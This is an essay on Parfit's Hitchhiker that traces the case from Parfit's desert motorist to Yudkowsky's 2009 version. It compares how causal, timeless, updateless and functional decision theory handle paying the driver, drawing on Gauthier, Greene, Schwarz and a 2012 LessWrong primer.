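# Causal and timeless decision theory on Parfit's Hitchhiker, with the 2012 LessWrong primer

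## Parfit's case, the LessWrong version and what the primer says

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. A traveller is stuck in a desert with no money on him. A driver offers him a lift into town if he will pay on arrival. She is very good at reading people, and she will take him only if she sees that he will pay. Once in town, the traveller has what he wanted, and nobody can make him pay. If he is the sort of person who would then keep the money, the driver sees this in the desert and leaves without him.

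Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, the fare is $1,000, and staying in the desert is worth $0. A traveller who pays ends up with $999,000. One who rode into town and kept his money would end up with $1,000,000, but a driver who correctly predicts this will leave him in the desert with $0. The puzzle arises because in the desert it is better by $999,000 to be someone who will pay, but once he is in town it is better by $1,000 to keep the money.

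Decision theorists usually compare actions by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

If utility is measured in dollars, an action with a 90% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000 has an expected utility of 900 − 200 = 700. The theories in dispute here agree on how to combine probabilities and utilities. They disagree about the probabilities themselves, that is, about what else the agent should assume varies when it imagines taking different actions.

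Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. When comparing acts, the agent holds fixed whatever those acts cannot causally influence. Paying in town has no effect on what the driver decided in the desert, so a traveller who follows CDT and cares only about his own gain keeps the $1,000.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under TDT, an agent should choose as if setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever that output has effects. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky extends the networks that causal theorists use to represent decisions so that they can also represent uncertainty about correlated computations, and he treats the decision-maker as one of those computations. If the driver's forecast depends on what the traveller's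 reasoning will produce, the result of that reasoning affects what happens in the desert as well as in town.

### The motorist in *Reasons and Persons*

The desert case comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) begins by asking whether what he calls the Self-interest Theory, or S, is self-defeating. He was not targeting causal or timeless decision theory. According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible for himself. He has most reason to do whatever would be best for him, and it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for him.

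Someone can do badly out of self-interest because he pursues it incompetently. For example, a man who steals whenever he expects to get away with it may often be wrong and go to prison. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault lies in the man and not in S. He is interested in people who never make mistakes of that kind and are still worse off because of their disposition. He calls these people "never self-denying", meaning that they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Parfit prefers this term to "self-interested" because such people may well act on other desires, for instance by helping a friend out of love, provided they don't expect to lose by it.

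Parfit's first illustration is a writer, Kate, who cares so much about the quality of her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked a little less hard, but she could only stop ever overworking by caring much less about the books, and then the work would bore her. If happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate is better off with a disposition that sometimes leads her to do what is worse for her. But if a person's good lies in fulfilling her desires, Kate's overwork may be good for her, because it serves her strongest desire. Parfit therefore needs another example for readers who are not hedonists, and he sets it in a desert.

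In Parfit's case, he is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. But he is "transparent": he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is never self-denying. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. The stranger can tell that the promise is insincere and drives on, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him, he would have got home.

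Parfit thinks the stranded man cannot simply decide by the road to keep his promise, even though the decision would be better for him. The man knows that he is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what is worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not hand over the reward, and he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. To make the decision, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying. Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true, so he can decide to keep his promise only if his disposition really does change.

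The traveller in Parfit's story is a motorist whose car has broken down, not a hitchhiker. He loses a night rather than his life, and Parfit does not specify the amount of the reward. Parfit concludes from the case that S can be "indirectly individually self-defeating". He applies that label to a theory when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well. He thinks this is probably true of S for most people during most of their lives. He does not think it refutes S, and he defends the theory against the charge that it fails in its own terms.

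Parfit's self-interest theory (S) is close to causal decision theory (CDT) but not identical to it. When Parfit explains what S implies about risky choices, he multiplies each benefit or harm by the chance that the act will produce it, which is causal reasoning. But S also requires a person to aim ultimately at his own good, while CDT leaves the agent's values open. A traveller who followed CDT and cared enough about keeping his word would pay the driver. To turn the desert case into a problem for CDT, someone had to specify the traveller's values as well as his method of choosing.

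### The dying traveller of 2009

Yudkowsky presented his version in July 2009 in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. A traveller is running out of water and will soon die when a driver stops. Both are perfectly selfish, ideal game-theoretic agents, and the driver is Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for his work on reading faces. He will take the traveller to town if it is in his interest, and he asks for $100 from a cash machine when they get there. The traveller sees that once in town he will have no motive to pay, but he says yes anyway. The driver accuses him of lying and leaves him to die, and Yudkowsky comments, "If only you weren't so rational!"

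Later retellings often raise the fare to $1,000, but this matters less than the other changes, since the sum is still small beside a life. Parfit's traveller fails because he cannot lie. Yudkowsky shifts the emphasis to the driver's skill, so the driver becomes a predictor whose behaviour depends on what the traveller will do. Making both men selfish rules out a free lift given out of pity or a payment made out of gratitude. Because the traveller now faces death rather than a bad night, it is much harder to dismiss the loss as an acceptable consequence of being rational.

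Parfit also stipulates a character trait and asks whether a man would be better off with a different one, whereas Yudkowsky stipulates a procedure for choosing and blames it for the death. Yudkowsky presents the refusal to pay as the standard result of "mainstream philosophy's causal decision theory", alongside that theory's answers to Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. His version can be used to test any decision theory by putting an agent who follows it in the traveller's place and working out what he would do at the cash machine, and therefore whether he lives.

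Yudkowsky also said in the post that he had a theory, "tentatively labeled" timeless decision theory, that covered all three problems without precommitment, a step taken in advance that fixes or forces a later act. He had not written it up, and he said it worked only where the other agent's decision could be treated as a function of one's own choice. The driver meets that condition by stipulation, because he rescues the traveller if and only if he predicts payment. Most of the post is about problems that Yudkowsky could not yet solve, which the hitchhiker case introduces.

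His version is the one still in use. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI alignment, introduces the story as "a problem for testing decision theories" and quotes the 2009 version at length. According to the entry, an agent pays and gets the lift if it follows functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017.

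### The primer of March 2012

By 2012 LessWrong had produced much technical argument about decision theory but very little for beginners. On 13 March the pseudonymous member orthonormal (2012) posted *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* for readers who wonder why people on the site "keep going on about decision theory". The primer defines a decision theory as an algorithm that takes an agent's knowledge and goals and returns an action. A chess program is a simple example, and so is an *E. coli* bacterium, which swims straight while conditions improve and tumbles in a random new direction more often when they get worse.

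For CDT, the setting is an agent X among several others, who all choose privately and then act at the same time. orthonormal defines CDT as the class of theories in which X assumes that its decision is independent of the others' simultaneous decisions, so X could choose differently without changing anyone else's choice. The post originally defined CDT as theories in which X lets an event affect the probability only of later events. A commenter, timtyler, pointed out that this does not imply independence, because identical twins may decide alike due to shared genes, with no influence running backwards in time. orthonormal agreed and rewrote the passage.

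Given independence, X can follow the simple rule of taking any option that does better whatever the others do. Such an option is called "dominant", and the primer has two worked problems in which choosing it leaves X with less money or utility.

In Newcomb's Problem, Omega, an honest alien with great predictive powers, shows X a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. X may take the opaque box alone or take both. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that X would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that X would take both. X follows CDT and reasons that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. X therefore takes both, as Omega predicted, and leaves with $1,000. X's cousin Z, who does not follow CDT, takes only the opaque box and leaves with $1,000,000.

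The Prisoner's Dilemma involves two collaborators with different goals for a shared project. If both cooperate, each gets 50 points. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 70 and the cooperator 10. If both defect, each gets 30. X, which follows CDT, defects because doing so gains it 20 points whichever choice its partner makes. It defects even against a copy of itself, when it could prove that the two decisions will be identical, so both copies get 30 instead of the 50 they would have got by cooperating. Z cooperates with agents that share its decision theory and defects against everyone else, which already gives it better results than X.

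From these failures orthonormal derives five requirements for a better theory:

1. It should be at least as easy to formalise as CDT.
2. Its answers should be at least as good as CDT's. It should be right in one-player games, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss it should do at least as well as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone.
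3. It should do better than CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma, winning mutual cooperation from some partners with whom CDT ends in mutual defection. It should never cooperate with a partner who defects, and arguably it should defect against one who would cooperate regardless.
4. It should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's Problem.
5. It should be reasonably simple, without special rules bolted on for particular cases.

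The primer names TDT, updateless decision theory (UDT) and ambient decision theory among the candidates that seem to qualify. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that was best before any observations. The primer describes each theory in about a sentence, and orthonormal warns that these sentences "massively oversimplify". In the sentence on TDT, the agent treats its ultimate decision as the cause of both its own action and other agents' valid predictions of that action, then picks the decision that works best on that model.

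The text of the primer does not include Parfit's Hitchhiker, so it offers no verdict on the case. The three-part technical sequel that orthonormal posted in March and April 2012 does not use the case either. It pits computer programs against each other in a tournament and again works through Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the comments on the primer, a reader mentions the hitchhiker in passing during an argument about Omega. The closest orthonormal comes to the case is in a comment replying to someone who found the thought experiments too artificial to matter. There orthonormal complains that people have wrongly equated being rational with defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or with being unable to make a genuine promise when the stakes are high enough. The second complaint fits the traveller well, but orthonormal does not connect it with him.

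Applying the primer's definitions to the desert case therefore extends them, somewhat awkwardly. orthonormal defines CDT by what an agent assumes about simultaneous decisions, but the driver makes her choice well before the traveller reaches the cash machine. The wording that orthonormal dropped fits the case better, because payment comes after rescue, and an agent who assumes that only earlier events affect later ones will conclude that paying has no influence over the rescue. The sentence on TDT carries over more easily. The driver's reading of the traveller validly predicts what he will do, so one decision underlies both the reading and the payment. But the agent in Newcomb's Problem chooses without seeing inside the opaque box, whereas the traveller at the cash machine can see that he is already in town. The primer's one sentence on TDT leaves open what an agent following it should do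 with that knowledge.

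## Why causal decision theory refuses to pay, and whether refusing is rational

At the cash machine, a traveller who follows causal decision theory (CDT) compares $999,000 if he pays with $1,000,000 if he refuses. He refuses because that leaves him $1,000 better off, and the difference would be the same if rescue were worth a hundred times as much. This comparison needs the premise that a present act cannot affect a past one, which orthonormal's definition of CDT does not include. But nobody in this dispute thinks that paying in town physically causes anything in the desert.

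The traveller can already go through the same reasoning in the desert. He expects to have the same values and way of choosing when he gets to town, so he can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there with $0. By the standards of CDT he has made no mistake, because he loses the rescue only because he would refuse to pay in town, and he never gets to make that choice.

Besides a traveller with no concern for promises or gratitude, this result requires two conditions that Greene (2013) sets out in *Rationality and Success*. The traveller must be unable to commit himself irrevocably before the driver decides, and she must be unable to impose a cost of $1,000 or more on him if he refuses. The driver can be an imperfect judge. Greene supposes a 90% chance of rescue for someone who would pay and a 10% chance for someone who would not. With the stakes used here, a payer can expect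 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and a refuser 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. Payers do better on average once the driver judges both sorts of people correctly about 50.03% of the time.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory, CDT's main rival, also refuses to pay. Such an agent picks the act that would be the best news about how things stand, but a man who can see that he is in town learns nothing about his rescue from paying. Greene therefore targets the wider practice of "straightforward maximization", which means choosing whatever has the highest expected value at the moment of choice.

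### Could he simply decide to keep his promise?

Parfit argued that the traveller can't get himself home by deciding in the desert to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) makes the same point with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer whose crops ripen first wants his neighbour's help, and would have to help with the neighbour's harvest a week later. But he is selling up and retiring to Florida, so once his own crops are in, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. To give a sincere assurance, he must intend to help and believe that he will. If he thinks that he is rational and that helping would be irrational, he can't believe that he will help. The neighbour knows this, so they each harvest alone.

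Even if the traveller managed to form the intention to pay, it might not save him. Greene argues that Parfit and Gauthier both misdescribe what makes a person "transparent", Parfit by appealing to detectable beliefs and Gauthier by appealing to detectable dispositions. Someone who sincerely means to pay may change his mind in town, and a driver who expects this has no reason to pick him up. She cares about his beliefs and intentions only as evidence of what he will do.

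In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the following afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. Greene points out that a straightforward maximiser who can acquire the intention before midnight and drop it afterwards gets the million and skips the toxin. This would no longer work if the billionaire instead paid for a correct forecast that you would drink. The driver in the desert likewise rescues you only if he correctly forecasts that you will pay.

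### What the traveller can do before the driver judges him

A traveller who follows CDT has good reason to guarantee that he will pay, provided he does so early enough to affect the driver's judgement. If the guarantee costs him *c*, he ends up with $999,000 − *c*, compared with $0 if he does nothing, so he should accept any cost below $999,000.

An enforceable contract would be enough. If breaking it carried a penalty of $5,000, refusing in town would leave him with $995,000 and paying would leave him with $999,000, so he would pay for ordinary causal reasons. A drug or a mechanical device that forced him to pay would also work. So would changing his character, if he could do so in time.

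orthonormal makes a similar point about artificial agents. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself, and that expects to face situations where a different theory would do better, will adopt a different theory. The primer adds a caveat: the rewritten agent will care only about decisions that others make after the rewriting. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on orthonormal's primer, suggested that the timing matters less than whether those decisions causally depend on the change. If the driver based her judgement on a brain scan from the previous week, for example, becoming trustworthy on the roadside would have no effect on it, and CDT would give the traveller no reason to bother.

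Under the contract, the traveller still decides in town whether to pay, and CDT supports paying. Binding, as Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defined it in a 2004 paper, removes that decision. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that executes a plan without deliberating. On this view, a rational agent may end up paying, or taking only one box in Newcomb's Problem, but never rationally decides to do so at the time. Binding therefore gets the traveller rescued without showing that CDT is wrong about the choice at the cash machine.

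Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that rational agents who do badly in such cases do so because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational. Greene does not accept this diagnosis. A traveller charming enough to talk the driver into anything would also get home, but that does not show that the stranded man's problem is a lack of charm. If the stranded man can bind himself, he faces a different decision problem from Parfit's, and we learn little about the original from his success in it.

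Schwarz doubts that binding oneself long before any desert trip is a sensible general policy. In a case called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's Problem. Everyone does best to take both boxes in the Revenge version, but those who committed themselves to taking one box in the original get $1,000, while those who would have taken two get $1,001,000. Without knowing which demon one is likelier to meet, one can't say which commitment is worth having. The traveller doesn't face this uncertainty, since he can see what sort of driver has stopped.

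### Parfit's case for rational irrationality

Parfit accepts that the traveller would be better off if he were someone who pays, but denies that this makes paying rational. His argument is about the Self-interest Theory (S), and it applies equally to CDT when the agent cares only about himself.

Under the self-interest theory (S), a person's aim is to have a good life, and being rational is not a separate aim. Parfit calls the never self-denying disposition "supremely rational" under S. But if that disposition would leave the hitchhiker in the desert, S implies that he should get rid of it and that keeping it would be irrational. If he could have become trustworthy and didn't, he has gone against S, so his being left in the desert is no objection to the theory. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after refusing to move to a healthier climate, where nobody would blame the doctor who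 advised the move. He discusses separately the harder case of people who can change neither their dispositions nor their beliefs about rationality.

A strange consequence of this defence is that it can be rational under S to turn oneself into someone who will act irrationally by the standards of S. Parfit thinks any plausible theory must allow this, and gives a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, to avoid being identified. The man has a drug that makes people briefly insane, and he drinks it. He then reels about telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats and torture are now useless against him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational even though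 what the man does under its influence is still crazy, and Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

The case is a counterexample to a principle Parfit labels G1: if it is rational to give yourself a motive and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. Even if G1 were true, it would not have helped the traveller much, because its second condition no longer holds when he has to decide whether to pay. By then his willingness to pay has already got him to town, and he would gain $1,000 by losing it.

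Another argument from useful dispositions to rational acts relies on belief. Perhaps nobody can become trustworthy without believing that it is rational to keep costly promises. If so, S may imply that people should acquire this belief, and some philosophers conclude that the belief must be justified. Parfit first replies that if S is true, the belief is false, because it contradicts S. If S is false, its implications about which beliefs to acquire do not support the belief.

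Parfit knows that some people find this unconvincing, so he adds a story, My Slavery. Two people share a desert island, and both are transparent and never self-denying. One makes himself a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats even at ruinous cost to himself. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he uses it to make the other man his slave. The slave's best way out is to become a "threat-ignorer", and Parfit supposes that this requires him to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Becoming one is a good gamble, since threatening someone who will certainly ignore the threat is pointless. But the bomber has a lapse of memory, demands a coconut, and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The other man refuses, knowing exactly what will happen, and both die.

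Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire his belief but irrational for him to act on it, since refusing was "disastrous for me and better for no one". He therefore rejects the principle he calls G2, that if it is rational to make yourself believe an act is rational, then the act *is* rational. By the same reasoning, the traveller in the desert may have had an excellent reason to convince himself that paying is rational, and still be mistaken. The philosopher Richard Chappell presented Parfit's argument in a 2010 LessWrong post to challenge readers who held that one should act on whatever dispositions it would be best to have.

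### Gauthier and Greene on the other side

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes the view of Gauthier, his main opponent, that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for you, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. On this view, a traveller who made himself trustworthy to get home acts rationally when he pays the fare, even though he knows that paying makes him worse off.

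Gauthier argues in his 1994 article that the reason for honouring an assurance comes from the whole course of action it belongs to. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the traveller would most like to promise sincerely, ride into town and then refuse to pay, a course worth $1,000,000. But he cannot choose that course as a whole, because promising sincerely involves intending to pay. The best course he *can* choose is to promise and pay, which is worth $999,000, and he has reason to pay in town because paying is part of that course. He could not have promised sincerely if he had expected to treat the extra $1,000 as a sufficient reason for refusing.

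Gauthier also considers the reply that a rational person who harvests alone has done as well as a rational person can. He thinks this confuses being rational with a limitation like poor eyesight or a bad memory. Rationality is supposed to select among the acts open to someone, and it should be troubling if a person who always acts successfully on his reasons can expect a worse life than he might have had. But Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them always leads to the best life, because people deliberate from changing positions in time.

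MacIntosh (2022) says the standard behind this work is that the correct theory of practical rationality is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if people obeyed it. Greene adopts a similar standard and draws a more general theory from it. Just as reliabilists judge ways of forming beliefs by how dependably they lead to truth, Greene proposes judging ways of deciding by how dependably they produce what the agent values, given what the agent believes. By that measure, straightforward maximisation fails in Parfit's Hitchhiker, because people who practise it tend to do worse as a result of the choices they would make.

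Greene's replacement is "inceptive maximization", on which an agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, rather than choose the act with the highest expected value now. Before the driver judges the traveller, the plan of paying is worth $899,100 on Greene's probabilities and the plan of refusing is worth $100,000, so the traveller pays when he reaches town. The plans have to be evaluated from a point before the driver's prediction, because once the traveller is in the car, refusing is the better plan. Greene also does not want the theory to depend on a resolution the agent actually made, as the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" does, because someone who learns only afterwards that his choice was predicted had no opportunity to make one.

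The argument from success is weaker than these numbers suggest. Parfit agrees that payers do better, and so does anyone who would buy a binding device in the desert. The dispute is over whether the success of a way of deciding makes each act it produces rational, and Greene's reliabilism assumes that it does. A commenter on orthonormal's primer reported that the decision theorist James Joyce holds the opposite view. On Joyce's account, you may well wish you were not a causal decision theorist when you meet Newcomb's predictor, but you should still take both boxes once they are in front of you.

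### Do the threat cases carry over to promises?

Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer acts rationally in refusing the coconut, but later changed his position. In his 2001 essay, completed in 1994, Parfit sets out several versions of the view. The three that matter here give different results for a traveller who made himself trustworthy to be rescued.

| Version | Acting on a disposition is rational if | Refusing the coconut | Paying in town |
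|---|---|---|---|
| A | you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better | Rational | Rational |
| B | you have reason to believe that acquiring it did make your life go better | Irrational, unless it brought enough benefit earlier | Rational |
| C | you have reason to believe that having it now makes your life go better | Irrational | Irrational |

Gauthier moved from A to B to deal with the coconut case. Parfit responds with a revised story in which the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better overall, so version B still implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die within sight of rescue. Parfit thinks this can't be right. It would now be rational for the man to lose the disposition if he could, and it is hard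 to see why he must keep acting on it merely because it once saved him.

Version C avoids the problem, but it gives up the promises that Gauthier set out to defend. Parfit argues that trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement, but often not once they have to keep it. These periods sometimes overlap, because a person keeping one agreement may already be negotiating the next, but the traveller at the cash machine has nothing left to negotiate.

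Parfit allows that Gauthier's view is more attractive for promises than for threats. If we have gained from being trustworthy, he writes, we may think it rational to remain so when it becomes a burden, and talk of commitment makes sense there. The amounts at stake help to explain the difference. The traveller pays a thousandth of what the rescue was worth and ends up $999,000 better off than if nobody had trusted him, whereas the other man loses his life by refusing the coconut. But the amounts can't be the whole explanation, because in the revised story too the disposition has brought more than it finally takes away.

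A better explanation is that the traveller's rescue depended on a forecast of this particular payment, whereas the threat-ignorer's past survival did not depend on whether he would refuse this particular coconut. He could have given it up without making his earlier good fortune any less likely. Parfit's island cases show that a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act, which is enough to defeat G2 and Gauthier's general principle. They are less decisive against paying, because in them the earlier benefit did not depend on a forecast of the particular act.

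Parfit has an argument that might close the gap. Gauthier had defended nuclear retaliation by arguing that someone who accepts a policy of deterrence can't consistently reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis had objected that it can be rational to intend to retaliate even if it isn't rational to do it. Parfit sides with Lewis, saying that a useful policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". This works well if the driver judges the traveller's character, because a man of good character might still keep the money this once. If she predicts the act itself and never errs, as Yudkowsky's version nearly supposes, nobody is rescued without paying, and it is harder to call the payment a side-effect. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still refuse to pay, because the payment does not cause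 the driver's prediction, however reliably the two go together.

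## Why timeless decision theory pays, and whether it still pays after the rescue

To apply timeless decision theory (TDT), the traveller needs a way to work out what would happen if his reasoning reached a different conclusion. Yudkowsky sketched one in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his August 2009 LessWrong summary of the theory.

### Adding a node for the computation

Yudkowsky starts from causal graphs, in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. To work out what an act would cause, a causal theorist performs "surgery" on the graph by cutting the arrows into the act's node, setting that node to a chosen value, and recalculating only the nodes downstream of it.

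Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to compute 123 × 456, and you know exactly how each is built and what state it starts in. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once you know all the causes of the two displays, reading one should give you no further information about the other. But if you haven't done the multiplication and you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, even though no signal has passed between them. In his 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky infers that the graph was missing a node for the unknown answer, with arrows to both displays. He claims that our uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules as our uncertainty about a cause, but warns against picturing an abstract number physically moving the machinery.

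An agent who is still deliberating is like someone who hasn't finished the sum, because the result of its reasoning is a fact it doesn't yet know. TDT therefore gives that result a node of its own, and the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the causal graph with a node for the output of the computation it is now running, and arrows from that node to everything that depends on the output.
2. Set the node to one of the available actions.
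3. Recalculate everything downstream and leave the rest alone.
4. Work out the expected utility, repeat for the other actions, and take the best.

Yudkowsky's formula, slightly tidied, is:

choose the A that maximises Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow", and the agent evaluates it by surgery on the graph. The agent takes whatever is to the right of the bar as given. A causal theorist would write "I do A" where Yudkowsky writes "this computation yields A".

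### The traveller's calculation

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the relevant computation determines what the traveller does at the cash machine. Its output settles whether he pays in town. He also goes through the same reasoning in the desert to predict what he will do later, and he can't keep the result from showing on his face. Setting the node to "refuse" therefore saves him $1,000 in town but also changes what the driver saw.

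Let *p* be the probability that the driver judges a traveller correctly, whether he would pay or refuse. With the stakes used here:

EU(pay) = *p* × $999,000

EU(refuse) = (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

Paying is better when *p* is above 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the driver 99% accuracy, which makes paying worth $989,010 and refusing $10,000. Greene's inceptive maximiser does similar arithmetic to find which plan was best before the driver made her judgement, whereas the TDT agent asks which output is best now, at the cash machine.

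This is why Yudkowsky says that his theory doesn't need precommitment. A TDT agent behaves as if he had bound himself in the desert, but his calculation doesn't include any earlier promise or resolution. He would pay even if he had never thought about it before reaching town. In the August 2009 summary, Yudkowsky calls the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best". A TDT traveller gets home without paying for a binding contract.

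The 2010 paper uses Newcomb's Problem to turn this saving into an argument against CDT. If the predictor is equally good at foreseeing people who resolved in advance and people who decide on the spot, both get the same money for the same choice. Yudkowsky thinks a theory that still recommends deciding early is inconsistent over time. He also gives the causal theorist's reply that someone who binds himself in advance causes the good outcome, while someone who decides later merely receives it. The arithmetic does not refute this reply, which is close to Parfit's denial that faring better makes paying rational.

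### Once he can see the town

TDT may not pay at all, for a more technical reason. By the time the traveller has to act, he knows the driver rescued him. If "rest of universe" in the formula includes the fact that he is in town, he is in town in every scenario he compares. Refusing to pay then has the higher expected utility, as it does under CDT, and the driver would have foreseen this and left him behind.

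orthonormal raised this possibility in a comment under the 2012 primer, while discussing what is now called the Transparent Newcomb's Problem. In this version you can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. orthonormal wrote that a CDT agent will always find the large box empty, that an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) will always find it full and leave the $1,000 behind, and that "TDT might two-box".

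A full box corresponds to being in town, and the $1,000 left behind corresponds to the fare. Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. The cases differ slightly because a person facing an empty box can still take the $1,000 in the other one, whereas a traveller left in the desert has no further choice.

orthonormal gave no argument for the remark about TDT, and Yudkowsky's summary lists Parfit's Hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. Who is right depends on how the traveller uses what he sees. The rescue is downstream of his output. If he sets the output to "refuse" and recalculates, the driver's reading changes and she probably leaves him behind, so refusing looks terrible. His observation still matters on this method, because it tells him which computation he is running, namely the one for what to do on finding oneself in town. But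 suppose he recalculates and then discards every scenario that conflicts with what he sees. With a 99% accurate driver, he throws away the 99% of cases in which she would have left a refuser behind. Only her mistakes remain, and in those cases refusing is worth the full $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky's wording doesn't quite settle which method he intended. In his summary, the agent conditions on "the known initial conditions" of its decision computation, which arguably include the sight of the town. The 2010 paper describes the procedure informally and postpones the formal algorithm.

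His July 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, contains better evidence, a problem now known as counterfactual mugging. Omega, the honest predictor from Newcomb's Problem, has tossed a fair coin. It decided beforehand that on heads it would ask you for $1,000, and that on tails it would give you $1,000,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays had an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, assuming that Omega predicts perfectly, but now paying just costs you $1,000.

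Yudkowsky believed that paying was right, but he wrote, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." His difficulty was that the coin does not depend on your decision, so recalculating with any imagined output leaves the coin on heads and the million out of reach. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the driver's choice does depend on the traveller's output, so recalculating changes whether the traveller was rescued.

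| What the agent holds fixed | Parfit's Hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it has observed | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only observed facts that don't depend on its output | Pays | Refuses |
| No observed facts | Pays | Pays |

Yudkowsky said that TDT could handle the hitchhiker but not the mugging, which matches only the middle row. So TDT as he understood it pays after the rescue. Still, orthonormal's "might" was reasonable, because Yudkowsky had not published a formal rule for handling observations.

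### How UDT and FDT remove the doubt

Wei Dai proposed what became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009. He treats the agent as a program, S, that takes all its memories and sense data as input and returns an output. S considers the programs that might describe the world, finds where they depend on what it returns for that input, and chooses the output that leads those programs to run the way it most prefers. It does not first rule out the possible worlds that conflict with the input.

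Dai works through a smaller version of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent starts with $100 and Omega flips a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. Dai's agent pays, even when its input is "heads".

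For the hitchhiker, the input is "I am in town". The world program depends on S's answer to that input twice, when the driver makes her forecast and when the traveller is at the cash machine. "Pay" is the better answer, and arriving in town gives the traveller no reason to revise it, because he was already evaluating what to do on arrival.

Functional decision theory (FDT) gets the same result with a graph like TDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares give the graph a separate node for the theory's output on each possible observation. A CDT agent who sees a full box considers only worlds where the box is full. An FDT agent instead switches to the node for "what I output on seeing a full box" and leaves open whether the box is full. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking only the large box is worth $990,010 and taking both is worth $11,000. These figures assume that the agent would take both boxes if the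 large one were empty. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy, meaning an action for every possible observation, but that this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

These theories make the traveller's answer definite by having him weigh scenarios he can see are false. Schwarz objects to this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In one of his examples, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the blackmail has already happened, and that avoiding it "isn't on the table". A traveller in town could say the same about being left in the desert. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its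 judgement from neutral premises.

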